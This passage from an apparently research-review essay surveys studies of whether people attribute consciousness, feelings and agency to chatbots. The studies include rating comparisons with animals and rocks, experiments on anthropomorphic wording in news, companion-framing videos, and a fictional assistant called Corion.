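Letting people explain their answers reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. In *Who's Sorry Now* (2025), a study of how chatbots should apologise, participants rated how accountable chatbots are and explained their ratings. About 30% described chatbots as machines without consciousness, even though the questions were about responsibility. The true share who think so is probably higher, because others may have thought it too obvious to mention.

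Some respondents may have no settled view. *Attribution of consciousness to non-human animals* cites evidence that people may form their judgements about AI consciousness on the spot, depending on how and when someone asks. In that case the survey creates the opinion it records, and none of the ten attitudes describes the respondent very well.

### How chatbots compare with ants and rocks

Low ratings are easier to interpret when compared with ratings, on the same scale, of things whose capacity to feel is much less disputed. Ladak and colleagues asked 975 US residents about 14 AI systems and 12 other entities. Each participant saw a random 13 of the 26, with a picture and a two-sentence description, and rated each one's capacity for pain and for pleasure from 0 ("not at all") to 100 ("a great deal"). The researchers averaged the two answers to get a score for experience, and did the same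 with questions about planning and self-control to get a score for agency.

ChatGPT's score for experience was not significantly different from a rock's or a hard drive's. Among the AI systems, the Roomba robot vacuum cleaner scored lowest at 4.86 and Jennie, a lifelike robot puppy, scored highest at 16.87. Even Jennie scored far below an ant, the lowest-scoring animal, and an adult human scored 96.93. People rated the AI systems considerably higher for agency. Jennie scored lowest of them at about 22, and Cicero, a program that plays the negotiation game Diplomacy, scored highest at about 39. A rock scored 4, and several of the systems scored about the same as a chicken.

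The wording of the descriptions may have influenced the ratings. Participants read that Replika offered "empathic interactions" and that Wysa, a mental health chatbot, held "empathic" conversations, while the text on ChatGPT mentioned only answering questions and providing information. Replika scored slightly higher than ChatGPT for experience, but Wysa did not differ significantly from ChatGPT. This weakly suggests that a single emotional word has little effect on ratings by itself, though the study wasn't a framing experiment and the three products differ in other ways.

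These results also suggest that some of the roughly 10% of Americans who said in the AIMS survey that ChatGPT is sentient don't attribute much feeling to it when they have to give a number. That survey's definition of sentience is close to what Ladak and colleagues measured. Suppose 10% of their participants had rated ChatGPT at 50, well below a human but clearly a feeling being, and everyone else had rated it the same as a rock. ChatGPT's average would have been several points above the rock's, and with nearly 500 ratings per entity, the study would probably have detected the difference. This is a rough argument, because the surveys used different samples at different times.

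Caviola reviews a wider set of studies and similarly concludes that most laypeople don't think current AI is sentient in any way that matters morally. They rate it below humans and other mammals, and in most cases below ants. He argues that the non-zero ratings in Colombatto and Fleming's survey are too low to matter much morally. Some of his evidence is older than modern chatbots. In Gray and colleagues' survey, the robot Kismet ranked about level with the dead woman on experience. In a 2008 study, people in Australia, China and Italy rated robots near the bottom of the scale for emotion, so this scepticism wasn't confined to the United States.

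People remain sceptical even about imaginary systems that are far more humanlike. Caviola describes a study he ran with Ladak, in which participants imagined a video call in 2200 with a new colleague called Emma. She seems entirely human but turns out to be an AI, and experts all agree that she has real feelings. Even so, 70% of participants attributed more sentience to an ant than to Emma. In other versions, participants had known her for a year, or she had a lifelike robot body, or her mind was an exact digital copy of a human brain. None of these changes raised her average rating above the ant's.

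Participants might react differently if they met Emma, and Caviola cautions that people are poor at imagining such encounters. He also notes that when asked in the abstract whether AI will ever have subjective experience, people give it a much better chance than their reaction to Emma would suggest. This apparent contradiction may be another sign that many people don't have a stable belief on the question.

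*Attribution of consciousness to non-human animals* offers a different interpretation, a "double bias" in which people attribute too little consciousness to animals and too much to chatbots. The paper measures people's judgements against the scientific evidence, so it could be right even if people rate every animal above every chatbot. But it also describes the public's attributions to language models as high, which is hard to reconcile with a study in which ChatGPT scored about the same as a rock.

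These comparisons have limits. A question about pain and pleasure would miss someone who thinks a chatbot has only neutral experiences, such as a bare awareness of words. Rating ChatGPT alongside chimpanzees and toddlers may make it look less conscious than it would on its own. Most participants in Ladak and colleagues' study rated products from a short description, so their ratings may be a poor guide to what someone thinks after months of talking to one.

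### When behaviour and ratings disagree

People might deny that a chatbot feels anything and still react as though it did, for example by feeling guilty after insulting it. *The robotic mentalist*, a paper on how credible people find robots, describes earlier findings that people may automatically infer mental states in similar ways for robots and humans, with most of the difference arising when they think deliberately. If that is true of chatbots too, surveys could understate how strongly people respond to them as minds. Peters writes that studies of AI consciousness attributions have relied exclusively on self-report, which would miss these automatic responses.

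One experiment did give people a reason to act against their feelings. In *Reluctance to Harm AI*, by Caviola and Allen, 394 participants played a three-round game with a version of ChatGPT. In each round they could "harm" it for a small payment. If they did, it described its pain at length and begged them to stop. If they declined, it thanked them. On average, participants harmed the AI in 1.8 of the 3 rounds, so they gave up the money about 40% of the time. *Moral Concern for AI*, a later version of the study, used a newer model and had 498 participants, who harmed the AI in an average of 1.4 of the 3 rounds.

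These people's ratings give little support to the idea that they secretly believed the AI could suffer. Caviola reports that in the earlier version, participants rated the AI's capacity to suffer at an average of 9.5 out of 100 before the game and 15.1 afterwards. When participants explained why they had held back, many said that harming the AI was "just wrong", that it would reflect badly on their character, or that people who do such things may go on to harm others. Someone could give any of these reasons while thinking that the AI feels nothing.

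Other explanations are possible. Pages of pleading are unpleasant to read, and the payment was small. Participants knew they were in a study and may have wanted to look kind. In the later version, those who scored higher on selfishness and psychopathy were more willing to harm the AI. A general reluctance to be cruel would explain this at least as well as a hidden belief about machines.

Ladak and colleagues' survey gives some further evidence that people's moral reactions don't depend only on how much they think an entity can feel. Participants also rated how wrong it would be to harm each entity and how much moral concern it deserved. On this measure, a rock scored about 12 and the Roomba scored 18, although the Roomba scored only about 5 for experience. People may object to damaging something because it belongs to someone, or because they dislike destruction.

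Caviola proposes a more demanding test of whether people would make real sacrifices for an AI, such as giving up resources they could have spent on themselves or on relieving human suffering. Someone who was only playing along would probably refuse. But this test would not distinguish belief from what Peters calls acceptance, since a person who thinks there is a 5% chance that chatbots suffer might make such a sacrifice as a precaution. Researchers would still have to ask people why they made it.

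Researchers can also measure associations that people may not be aware of, and the best-known method is the implicit association test, which compares how quickly people sort words or pictures when two categories share a response key. Peters suggests using it to see whether people associate chatbots with consciousness. The test has had mixed results with robots. *Diversity Training With Robots* used it to measure how strongly people preferred humans to robots, and found that this preference was almost unrelated to the attitudes they reported. People who showed a stronger preference for humans on the test at the end of the study attributed less mind to robots (a moderate correlation of about −0.35), but scores from the start of the study showed no such correlation. *A Cross-Cultural Comparison on Implicit and Explicit Attitudes Towards Artificial Agents* adds that the test treats humans and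 robots as opposites, though people may not think of them that way.

The most direct new evidence comes from a brain-recording study, *Altered neural processing of evaluative feedback from presumed conscious AI* (Peters, Ohlsen and colleagues, 2026; a different Peters). Its 40 participants received random positive, neutral and negative feedback about themselves. They believed that it came from another person, from ChatGPT or from "AICA-2", supposedly a new AI capable of conscious processing. They rated AICA-2 as somewhat more conscious than ChatGPT (d = 0.37), but far less conscious than the human.

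The researchers measured two electrical brain responses. The first begins about 200 milliseconds after a stimulus and reflects early attention. On the left side of the head, it was slightly stronger for AICA-2 than for ChatGPT (d = 0.16), and people who saw a bigger difference in consciousness between the two systems also tended to show a bigger difference in this response (|r| = 0.43). The second begins after about 400 milliseconds and reflects more deliberate evaluation. It was stronger for the human than for either AI. It did not differ between the two AIs in the main analysis, but an exploratory analysis of sensors nearer the front of the head did find a difference.

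This could mean that describing an AI as conscious changes how much attention people pay to it before they have time to think. But the correlation was exploratory, and with 40 people the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.65. AICA-2 was also unfamiliar, while most participants had presumably heard of ChatGPT, and people may simply pay more attention to something new.

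## Does mentalistic wording in news and explainers change what readers think of AI?

In the AICA-2 study, researchers told people explicitly that the system was capable of conscious processing. Journalists and companies rarely go that far, but they do write that a model "learns", "understands" or "decides", and critics worry that these verbs lead readers to think it has a mind.

In the most careful experiment so far, researchers in 2026 rewrote real articles about AI to use more or less mental wording. The two versions had almost the same effect on what readers thought about AI's risks and benefits, which gives little support to critics of such wording. But the researchers didn't ask readers whether the AI seemed conscious or able to feel, so the experiment tested only some of the critics' concerns.

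### How common is the wording?

In *Exploring Supervised Approaches to the Detection of Anthropomorphic Language in the Reporting of NLP Venues*, Shardlow, Williams and colleagues (2025) hand-labelled news articles and research abstracts from the same year. They found some anthropomorphic description of AI in 88% of the news articles and 74% of the abstracts, which came from a leading series of language technology conferences.

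These numbers make the wording sound constant, but they count a whole article if a single sentence qualifies. Lonke, Bloem and Sommerauer (2025), in *AnthroSet*, give the figures for individual sentences in the same collection. Of 4,340 sentences, 77% had no anthropomorphic wording, 19.3% were ambiguous and 3.7% were explicit. The two sets of figures fit together well. If 23% of sentences qualify and they are scattered at random, the chance that a text of eight sentences contains at least one is

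1 − 0.77⁸ ≈ 0.88.

About five-sixths of the qualifying sentences are "ambiguous", the label Shardlow and colleagues used for wording that a specialist would recognise as a metaphor but a lay reader might take as describing human traits. Critics and defenders of mental wording disagree about whether lay readers actually take it that way, and counting sentences can't settle the question.

In a 2025 study, Aune, Mackiewicz and two other linguists and writing scholars examined the mental verbs that news writers use with "AI" and "ChatGPT". They had expected humanising language to be widespread, but the results left them less worried. According to News From The States, they found that even a verb like "learns" did not always humanise the technology in context. Aune called this "the exact opposite of what I was expecting".

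Other researchers have tried to automate the counting. Cheng, Gligorić and colleagues (2024), in *AnthroScore*, use a language model trained to fill in missing words. Take a sentence from a research abstract saying that, when a job arrives, the system must decide whether to admit it. The program blanks out "the system" and checks how probable the model finds "he" or "she" in the gap, compared with "it". The score for the sentence is

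A = log (probability of a human pronoun / probability of a non-human pronoun).

A score of 0 means that human and non-human pronouns are equally likely, and a score of 1 means that a human pronoun is about 2.7 times as likely. The average in a random sample of sentences was −3.28, so non-human pronouns were about 27 times as likely. The wording of a typical sentence about a model or an algorithm therefore clearly describes it as a thing.

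Cheng and colleagues ran the program on about 600,000 abstracts in computer science and statistics from 2007 to 2023, and on nearly 14,000 news headlines and opening lines about those papers. Scores rose steadily, papers about language models scored higher than those in most other areas, and the news texts scored much higher than the abstracts. Style may explain some of the gap between news texts and abstracts, because high-scoring sentences also tended to be shorter and more conversational, and headlines are probably both.

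The score also measures something narrower than whether a writer claims that AI has a mind. One high-scoring example says that large language models "don't actually think", which still makes them the subject of a verb usually used for people. A low-scoring example, which says that DeepMind has pioneered AI models able to mimic human cognition, comes much closer to saying that AI thinks.

Lonke and colleagues found a more basic problem: in the phrase "conscious AI systems", the program blanks out all three words, including "conscious", the word that makes the phrase anthropomorphic. They also found that people have trouble with the task. When two trained annotators labelled the same sentences as anthropomorphic, not anthropomorphic or unclear, their agreement was only 0.39 in one set and 0.22 in another, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Excluding sentences that either annotator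 called unclear raised agreement to 0.92 and 0.60.

So most news articles about AI probably contain some mental wording, but most of their sentences don't, and the blatant cases are fairly rare.

### Rewriting real articles

In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) asked US participants for their views on AI before and after they read seven or eight pages of articles. They collected 900 responses and kept the 815 from people who got at least seven of nine comprehension questions right. They also screened out anyone with a degree in computer science or a related field.

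Each participant read one of five randomly assigned packets. Two were about large language models, and two were about recommendation systems, the software that suggests products on Amazon or films on Netflix. For each topic, the researchers edited three articles into one version with anthropomorphic language and one without. The articles on language models were an explainer by the internet company Cloudflare, a feature in *MIT Technology Review* and OpenAI's announcement of its o1-preview model. The fifth packet, called Doomsday, contained unedited excerpts about the dangers of AI.

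When editing the texts, the researchers replaced verbs that people associate with humans, so that a model "processes" a problem instead of thinking about it. They also rewrote sentences to present the AI as a tool someone uses instead of the one doing the work. One version of the magazine feature reads "nobody fully understands how they think and make the decisions they do", while the other reads "nobody fully understands the mechanisms behind them".

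That pair differs almost only in wording, but some of the others also differ in content. One version describes recommendation systems as "smart engines" that make predictions, while the plainer version describes them as sets of algorithms that companies use to make predictions, which adds the information that companies are in charge. The plainer packets also kept established terms such as "deep learning", so they contained less mental wording rather than none.

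The survey covered five topics:

- **Responsibility.** Participants read about small and large mishaps, such as a restaurant's chatbot giving a customer the wrong opening hours, and ranked the user, the developer and the AI system from most to least responsible.
- **Loss of control.** They said how far they agreed with statements such as that humans may be unable to turn off sufficiently advanced AI.
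- **Job replacement.** They compared AI with human doctors and teachers 10 to 20 years from now, and said whether it would replace experts and human company.
- **Safety testing.** They judged how much testing can do to prevent various harms.
- **Societal impact.** They said whether AI is mostly good or mostly bad for society.

Together these gave 13 outcomes. For each one, the researchers subtracted the average change after reading in the group that read the other version from the average change in the group that read the anthropomorphic version. This removes any differences between the groups from before they read anything.

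### What a Bayes factor measures

Hou and colleagues chose a statistic that can distinguish evidence of no effect from data too weak to show anything either way. The more usual statistic is the p-value, the probability of getting a difference at least as large as the observed one if the wording has no effect. A low p-value is evidence of an effect, but a high one could mean either that there is no effect or that the study was too small to find it.

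A Bayes factor compares how well two hypotheses predicted the data. Here, the first hypothesis was that the wording makes no difference at all. The second was that it makes some difference, in either direction, and that small differences are more likely than large ones. The Bayes factor in favour of no effect is

BF₀₁ = probability of the data if there is no effect / probability of the data if there is some effect.

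For societal impact, BF₀₁ was 8.21, so the results were about eight times as likely if the wording has no effect as if it has one. Someone who first thought the two hypotheses equally likely should now put the chance of no effect at 8.21 / (8.21 + 1), or about 89%. The inverse of BF₀₁ is BF₁₀, which measures the evidence for an effect.

Hou and colleagues followed a common convention, treating a Bayes factor between ⅓ and 3 as inconclusive, one above 3 as moderate evidence, and one above 10 as strong evidence.

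The weak point of the method is that the researchers had to specify what "some effect" means. They assumed that the true effect, if there was one, came from a bell curve centred on zero, with a standard deviation of one-eighth of the width of the answer scale. On a five-point scale, that is half a point. A real effect of a tenth of a point would be much closer to zero than to the effects expected under this assumption, so the Bayes factor could favour "no effect" even though there was one.

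### Almost no difference between the versions

When Hou and colleagues combined the two topics, they found evidence of no effect on 12 of the 13 outcomes, with Bayes factors from 3.82 to 9.17, which they class as moderate evidence. The result for the remaining outcome, whether AI will be as good as human teachers, was inconclusive.

The differences were small. The table below gives the average changes for four of the outcomes. It weights the two topics equally, as the researchers did.

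| Outcome | Change after anthropomorphic version | Change after plainer version | Change after Doomsday packet | BF₀₁ for the wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Societal impact (higher = more positive) | +0.12 | +0.09 | −0.40 | 8.21 |
| Trust in safety testing (higher = more trust) | +0.17 | +0.20 | −0.32 | 7.96 |
| Loss of control (higher = more concern) | −0.52 | −0.55 | −0.14 | 7.14 |
| Rank of the AI as responsible (1 = most, 3 = least) | +0.01 | +0.02 | −0.07 | 7.32 |

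Based on a rough calculation from the published figures, the true difference between the two versions in ratings of societal impact is probably no more than about 0.15 points in either direction on a five-point scale. The Doomsday packet lowered the same rating by 0.40 points.

The researchers included the Doomsday packet to check whether people's answers would change after one reading. It clearly changed answers about societal impact (Bayes factor of about 147,000 in favour of a change) and safety testing (about 37). So a null result for the wording can't be explained by people never changing their minds during a survey.

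However, even the Doomsday packet had no clear effect on most of the other outcomes. Participants ranked responsibility for harms much the same before and after reading about catastrophic risks. If several pages of warnings don't change an answer, it isn't very surprising that swapping some verbs doesn't either, so I would put less weight on the null results for those outcomes.

Agreement with statements about loss of control fell in every group, but the researchers used different statements before and after the reading, so the later ones may have been harder to agree with. Comparing the groups with each other avoids this problem. Agreement fell by about 0.72 among people who had read about recommendation systems, 0.35 among those who had read about language models, and 0.14 among those who had read the warnings. The articles' topic therefore seems to have mattered a good deal, while the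 gap between the two wordings was 0.03.

The evidence is weaker when each topic is considered separately. For language models, seven of the 13 outcomes favoured no effect and five were inconclusive. The remaining outcome, whether people thought AI would match human teachers, leaned slightly towards an effect but was also inconclusive (BF₁₀ = 1.60). The share who thought so rose by about four percentage points with the anthropomorphic version and hardly changed with the plainer one. With 13 outcomes, one such result could easily occur by chance. For recommendation systems, ten outcomes favoured no effect and three were inconclusive.

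Hou and colleagues repeated these separate analyses with different assumptions about how large an effect to expect, and describe the results as generally consistent. No outcome showed clear evidence of an effect under any of these assumptions. But when they assumed effects half as large, the evidence still favoured no effect for only two of the 13 outcomes for language models and three for recommendation systems, and became inconclusive for the rest. The study is therefore better evidence against moderate effects than against small ones.

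### Did readers see more of a mind?

Hou and colleagues measured opinions about responsibility, control, jobs, testing and society, but they didn't measure mind perception or ask whether AI is sentient. The anthropomorphic packet could therefore have made readers more inclined to think that language models have experiences without changing their answers about doctors, safety tests and the overall effect of AI on society.

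The ranking of responsibility gives an indirect hint about perceived agency. In Gray and colleagues' survey, people thought characters with more agency deserved more punishment. If mental wording had made AI seem much more like an agent, we might expect participants to rank it as more responsible, but they didn't. Ranking three parties is a crude measure, though, since the AI could seem somewhat more responsible without overtaking the developer. It also doesn't measure perceived experience, which is what most people worried about belief in AI consciousness have in mind.

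Before and after reading, participants did a writing task in which they described a picture of a conversation between a person and a chatbot in a few sentences. A language model then counted the anthropomorphic phrases in each description. The researchers checked 100 descriptions by hand and found that 94% of the phrases the model had flagged were anthropomorphic, and that it had flagged 92% of the phrases they found themselves.

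Among participants who read about language models, there was strong evidence that the two versions did not affect their own wording differently (BF₀₁ = 17.96). The result for recommendation systems was inconclusive, as was the combined result (BF₀₁ = 2.89). So there is no good evidence that reading "the model thinks" leads people to write that way themselves.

The paper also reports "strong evidence" that people used more anthropomorphic language after reading the Doomsday packet, but it gives a Bayes factor of only 2.671. Under the paper's own convention, that is inconclusive, and strong evidence starts at 10. Either the number or the description must be wrong, and the appendix tables can't show which because they don't include the writing task. It is safer to treat the claim as unproven until the researchers clear this up.

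Even a clear result here would have been hard to interpret, because the count includes phrases that present the AI as acting on its own, such as "the chatbot explains the policy". It is difficult to describe a conversation without such phrases, and someone can use them while believing that the chatbot feels nothing, just as Shanahan's phone owner can say that the phone "thinks" it is in the car park.

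The content of the Cloudflare explainer is another reason to be cautious about generalizing the null result. Its mental words, such as "understand", "learn" and "recognize", are mostly about thinking rather than feeling. The article also explains how the system works, for example that it associates words after seeing them together millions of times. Such an explanation, which a headline lacks, may make it easier for readers to take the mental words as shorthand.

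### Trust in products

In *From “AI” to Probabilistic Automation* (2024), Inie, Druga and colleagues tested whether mental wording makes people trust a product more. They invented 16 products, paired by type, and wrote two short pitches for each, one anthropomorphic and one plainer. For example, a restaurant app either "understands your dining preferences" or "creates a model of your dining inclinations". Each of the 954 participants, most of them from South Africa and the UK, saw all eight pairs and chose which product in each they would trust. One product in each pair, picked at random, had the anthropomorphic pitch, and the other had the plainer one.

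When people thought about using the products themselves, they picked the one with the anthropomorphic pitch in 2,544 of 4,985 choices (51%). They also picked it 51% of the time when judging which product would give its users better output. Neither share is significantly different from half. With this many choices, the true share is unlikely to be more than two or three percentage points from half, at least for pitches like these.

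Opposing effects could cancel out in the average, so the researchers also looked at different kinds of wording. The most relevant kind here is verbs of thinking, such as "understands" and "remembers". In the first of two studies, pitches for recommendation apps and personal assistants used these verbs, and people chose the products described this way 56.5% of the time, which looks like an effect of mental wording.

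In the second study, however, Inie and colleagues gave the thinking verbs to the tutoring and shopping apps. People no longer preferred the anthropomorphic pitches for these products, choosing them 50% of the time (304 of 610 choices). The recommendation apps and personal assistants now had action verbs, such as "collects" and "chooses", and people still chose their anthropomorphic pitches 55% of the time. In the first study, people had chosen pitches with similar verbs for trucks, buses and drones only 47% of the time. So the preference seems to have depended more on the products, or on how their pitches read, than on thinking verbs. The researchers also ran many comparisons, and a few would come out significant by chance.

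Age was the only participant characteristic related to preference. People aged 61 to 65 strongly preferred the anthropomorphic pitches, while those over 65 preferred the plainer ones. The groups had only 26 and 37 people, and it's hard to think why the preference would reverse at 66.

Some participants didn't realise that the plainer pitches described AI. The email assistant, for example, was "powered by artificial intelligence" in one version and by "automatic pattern matching" in the other. A participant who chose the plainer version wrote that they would trust it with their data more than any AI. For participants like this, the experiment compared a product that uses AI with one that apparently doesn't, so a dislike of AI could have hidden some benefit of the mental wording. Avoiding familiar terms can also mislead, since a more technically accurate description left some people wrongly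 believing that the product didn't use AI.

Hou and colleagues cite a second study, by Dorsch and Deroy (2025), that found no overall effect on how people judge AI products. It compared labelling AI in cars "trustworthy", a word people often use of each other, with labelling it "reliable", which suits a machine just as well. Hou and colleagues take the two studies to suggest that any effects depend on the technology, the exact wording and the outcome.

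Trust is also a poor measure of how much of a mind people think AI has. In Colombatto and colleagues' follow-up study, people who rated ChatGPT as more conscious were no more likely to take its advice. So a finding that wording doesn't affect trust doesn't rule out an effect on beliefs about consciousness.

### A result in the other direction

The experiments so far measured people's considered opinions. In a doctoral dissertation, Petersen (2025) also used eye-tracking, which can pick up reactions that people don't notice or report. He found that agentive wording, which presents the AI as the one doing something, did have effects.

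Readers who saw this wording held AI more responsible for both good and bad outcomes. They also seemed to treat it more as an agent than as an object. People generally suspect an agent behind bad outcomes more readily than behind good ones, and the wording reduced this difference. It also made it easier for them to read sentences in which an AI is the subject of a verb normally used for living things. Petersen concludes that such wording carries a high risk of unconscious anthropomorphism, especially for readers who already tend to anthropomorphize AI.

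The finding about responsibility conflicts with Hou and colleagues' null result, possibly because wording matters more when it describes the event that people are judging. In Hou and colleagues' study, everyone read the same descriptions of the mishaps, and the wording differed only in the articles they read beforehand. Ranking the AI against the user and the developer may also have been too coarse to reveal a small change.

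The eye-tracking result may only reflect growing familiarity with the wording. People read almost any unusual combination of words more easily after seeing a few examples, so someone who has just read several sentences about what an AI "decided" may read the next one faster without having changed their mind about AI.

If Petersen is right, mental wording may affect quick reactions more than opinions, which would fit the earlier evidence that people respond to robots and chatbots in ways they wouldn't endorse on reflection. But his results concern agency, and people can see AI as something that acts and can be blamed without thinking that it feels pain. People in the surveys readily attributed agency to ChatGPT but denied that it could feel things like pain. Another experiment showed people videos about chatbots as companions and asked which mental capacities they thought chatbots had, but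 the videos differed in what they said about chatbots as well as in their verbs.

### One reading and many

Hou and colleagues stress that they tested a single session, which took participants 38 minutes on average. Mental wording might work slowly, through thousands of small exposures over years. Cheng and colleagues draw on a theory of metaphor that supports this possibility. According to the theory, as people repeat a metaphor, it comes to seem self-evident and they stop noticing it, but it still shapes how they think about the subject.

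Small effects can also matter when many people are exposed. Suppose that 10% of US adults would call a chatbot sentient, and that mental wording shifts everyone's underlying judgement by a d of 0.1, too little for most experiments to detect. If these judgements follow a bell curve, the share would rise to about 12%, or around 5 million more people.

The participants had also been exposed to this wording for years before the study. Nearly nine in ten had used a chatbot, and presumably all of them had heard that machines "learn". If that exposure had already shaped their views, one more packet wouldn't add much, and removing the mental verbs from a few pages wouldn't undo it. The experiment would give the same null result whether mental wording has no effect or had a large one before the study began.

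This argument gives a reason why the evidence might not refute the critics' view, but it doesn't support that view. Repetition could just as well have the opposite effect. Engineers have talked about computer "memory" for decades, and hardly anyone thinks a laptop remembers things the way a person does. The word has acquired a second, technical meaning, and people switch between the two easily. "Learning" may be acquiring a technical meaning for AI in the same way.

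Trends over time offer only weak evidence. Both Cheng and colleagues and Shardlow and colleagues found that anthropomorphic language in research papers has increased. If such language had a large cumulative effect, belief in AI sentience should have grown too, but it hardly changed in the AIMS survey from 2021 to 2023. But two years is a short period, few members of the public read research papers, and ChatGPT's release in between could have pushed opinion in either direction.

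A better test would randomise the wording for much longer. Researchers could give volunteers a news app that rewrites the verbs in stories about AI for several months, then ask them whether they think chatbots can feel pain, plan or be conscious. They could also ask these questions at the end of a single-session study like Hou and colleagues', with almost no extra work.

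## What happens when people are told that an AI is a companion, acts on its own or has feelings?

Hou and colleagues tried to change only the words in their articles and keep the facts the same. Two other research teams changed what people learned about AI, and this had clearer effects. One team showed people a short video that presented chatbots as companions and said that talking to one is like talking to a caring friend. These people rated chatbots about half a point higher on a seven-point scale, for both thinking and emotional capacities. The other team told people that a fictional assistant sets its own goals or has moods. Those who read that it acts on its own rated its capacity to feel much higher, though the text never mentioned feelings.

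The finding about the fictional assistant matters most for the argument over mentalistic wording, because it suggests that people infer a system's feelings from its actions. But the comparison group had read that the assistant could not act on its own. The effect was also about four-fifths smaller in later experiments, where participants learned whether the assistant had feelings.

### Machine, tool or companion

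Chatbot companies, teachers and journalists describe language models in different ways. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (Chen, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on whether these descriptions affect what people believe about the models. The researchers recruited 470 US adults in November 2024. None had a background in computer science or claimed more than basic knowledge of AI, though about 86% had used ChatGPT. Each person was randomly assigned to watch one of three videos or no video.

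The videos, all under five minutes long, followed Dennett's three stances:

- **Machine (physical stance).** The narrator explained that a language model picks up clues from the text so far, gives every word in its vocabulary a probability, and chooses one of the likeliest as the next word.
- **Tool (design stance).** The narrator listed uses such as summarising and rewriting, and gave tips, such as asking about the top tourist attractions in Paris instead of just about Paris.
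- **Companion (intentional stance).** The narrator presented AI companions as a response to loneliness, compared them to "a close friend who truly cares about you", and concluded that language models are "social and intelligent beings".

Chen and colleagues kept the rest of the videos as similar as they could, with the same narrator, similar graphics, and matching sections on earlier chatbots and training data. These sections still differed slightly. The machine video described training as comparing a predicted word with the true one, while the companion video described models learning to "understand human experiences". The model appeared as a labelled box in the first two videos and as a robot in the companion video. Because the companion video combined new claims, mentalistic wording and a more human-looking picture, the experiment can't show how much each contributed.

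Participants then rated language models on 40 capacities, from 1 (not at all capable) to 7 (highly capable). The researchers took 34 of these from Weisman and colleagues' 2017 study and six from Colombatto and Fleming. A factor analysis sorted the capacities into three groups, which the researchers called cognitive, emotional and physiological.

| Capacities | Average after companion video | Average in the other three groups | Difference |
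|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive | 5.00 | 4.47 | 0.53 |
| Emotional | 2.15 | 1.62 | 0.53 |
| Physiological | 1.14 | 1.12 | 0.02 |

A difference of 0.53 is about 9% of the scale's range. Chen and colleagues don't report d, but their confidence intervals imply a d of very roughly 0.65, a medium effect. Even after the companion video, the average emotional rating was close to the bottom of the scale. The video made people less sure that language models lack emotional capacities, but it didn't persuade the average viewer that they have them.

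The machine and tool videos did not lower the ratings compared with watching no video, even though the cognitive ratings, unlike the emotional ones, had plenty of room to fall. Learning that a model works by predicting the next word apparently didn't make people think it knows or remembers less. They may have taken this as an explanation of how the model does these things, not as evidence that it doesn't do them. If so, describing AI more mechanically may do little to correct people's existing beliefs.

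Participants could also have been repeating what they had just heard. The instructions asked them to answer based on their prior experience and "what you just learned in the video", and before they began, they had to write down one or two things they had learned. The researchers reran the analysis without the five capacities that the companion video had mentioned. The effect remained, with only slightly weaker statistical evidence (χ² fell from 37.9 to 30.0). So people extended the message to capacities that the narrator hadn't named, which makes simple repetition an unlikely explanation. But someone who could tell that the video was promoting AI companions might have rated every capacity higher to go along with it.

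### How much of this is about feelings?

The label "emotional" can mislead, because the group includes free will, thoughts, intentions, beliefs and self-awareness, several of which a functionalist could attribute to a system without claiming that it feels anything. Chen and colleagues dropped "experiencing pain" and "experiencing guilt" from Weisman and colleagues' list after a small pilot study suggested that it contained too many items about sensing and feeling. The experiment therefore omits pain, which is one of the clearest tests of whether someone thinks a system is sentient. "Being conscious" was on the original list and was not among the six items the researchers removed, but an average over many capacities doesn't show how much the rating for that one changed.

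Chen and colleagues repeated the experiment in August 2025 with 604 new participants. The companion video raised ratings again, and there was no evidence that its effect had changed. But the researchers asked about only ten capacities. The five emotional ones were free will, thoughts, intentions, beliefs and self-awareness, chosen partly because they seemed relevant to whether people would rely on a chatbot. The replication is good evidence that the video makes language models seem more like agents with minds of their own, but it did not test whether people think the models can be happy or suffer.

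Between the two studies, the average cognitive rating on these ten capacities fell from 5.58 to 5.22, while the emotional rating hardly changed (from 2.14 to 2.19). Chen and colleagues suggest that growing familiarity with chatbots could explain the fall. The samples may also have differed from the start, because the first study screened people by how much they said they knew about AI and the second by how often they used it.

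### Does the video change how people use a chatbot?

In the second study, participants also answered eight difficult factual questions, such as whether food takes 7 or 30 seconds to reach the stomach. Each question came with an answer from a fictional language model called Theta. Half of Theta's answers were correct, and half contained a contradiction, such as stating that divers can visit the sunken city of Port Royal and then that the government has banned diving there. The researchers measured reliance by how often people gave the same answer as Theta.

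The video people watched made no significant difference overall to how often they agreed with Theta. They agreed 77% of the time after the companion video, 75% after the machine video, 74% after the tool video and 76% with no video. The companion video had made people attribute more of a mind to language models, but it did not make them follow a model's advice more often. In the first study, people who watched the companion video reported less trust in language models' output than those who watched the tool video (4.31 against 4.77 out of 7).

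The one exception was that contradictions in Theta's answers reduced agreement most among people who had watched the machine video. Their agreement fell from 87% to 57%, compared with a fall from 85% to 62% across all participants, and it fell in every group. Chen and colleagues suggest that presenting language models as machines may help people stay vigilant. The extra caution didn't help much in this task, because Theta's answers contained contradictions as often when they were right as when they were wrong. People answered about 45% of the questions correctly whether or not there was a contradiction. Outside the laboratory, a contradiction is probably a better sign of an error, so vigilance could be more useful.

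In an exploratory analysis, people who gave language models higher cognitive ratings agreed with Theta more often, but emotional ratings showed no such link. Colombatto and colleagues found a similar pattern in how people took advice attributed to ChatGPT.

Using Theta also seems to have undone part of the video's effect. Among people who had watched the companion video, those who answered the questions before rating language models gave an average cognitive rating of 5.41, compared with 5.83 for those who rated them first. Half of the answers the first group had seen from Theta were wrong, so they had good reason to think less of its abilities. Their emotional ratings showed no comparable drop, perhaps because wrong answers have little bearing on whether a system has intentions or free will.

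### An assistant called Corion

The companion video presented language models both as agents and as beings that care. In *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI*, Pauketat, Shank and colleagues (2026) separated these ideas in four experiments. They defined autonomy as the capacity to govern oneself and sentience as the capacity to sense and feel. Their definition of sentience is broader than the one based on good and bad experiences, and this affects how to interpret the results.

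All four experiments were about Corion, an invented "smart artificial assistant" that does calculations, solves problems, and searches for and summarises information. In Experiment 1, 254 US adults each read one of two matched lists of seven facts about Corion, followed by a short example. In the autonomous version, Corion "can turn themselves on at any time" and acts completely independently of others. In the example, when a cool breeze lowered the room's temperature, Corion turned on, decided to stop doing calculations, and spent a long time reading about wind and heat instead. In the non-autonomous version, Corion can never turn itself on, and in the example it stayed off until someone needed a calculation.

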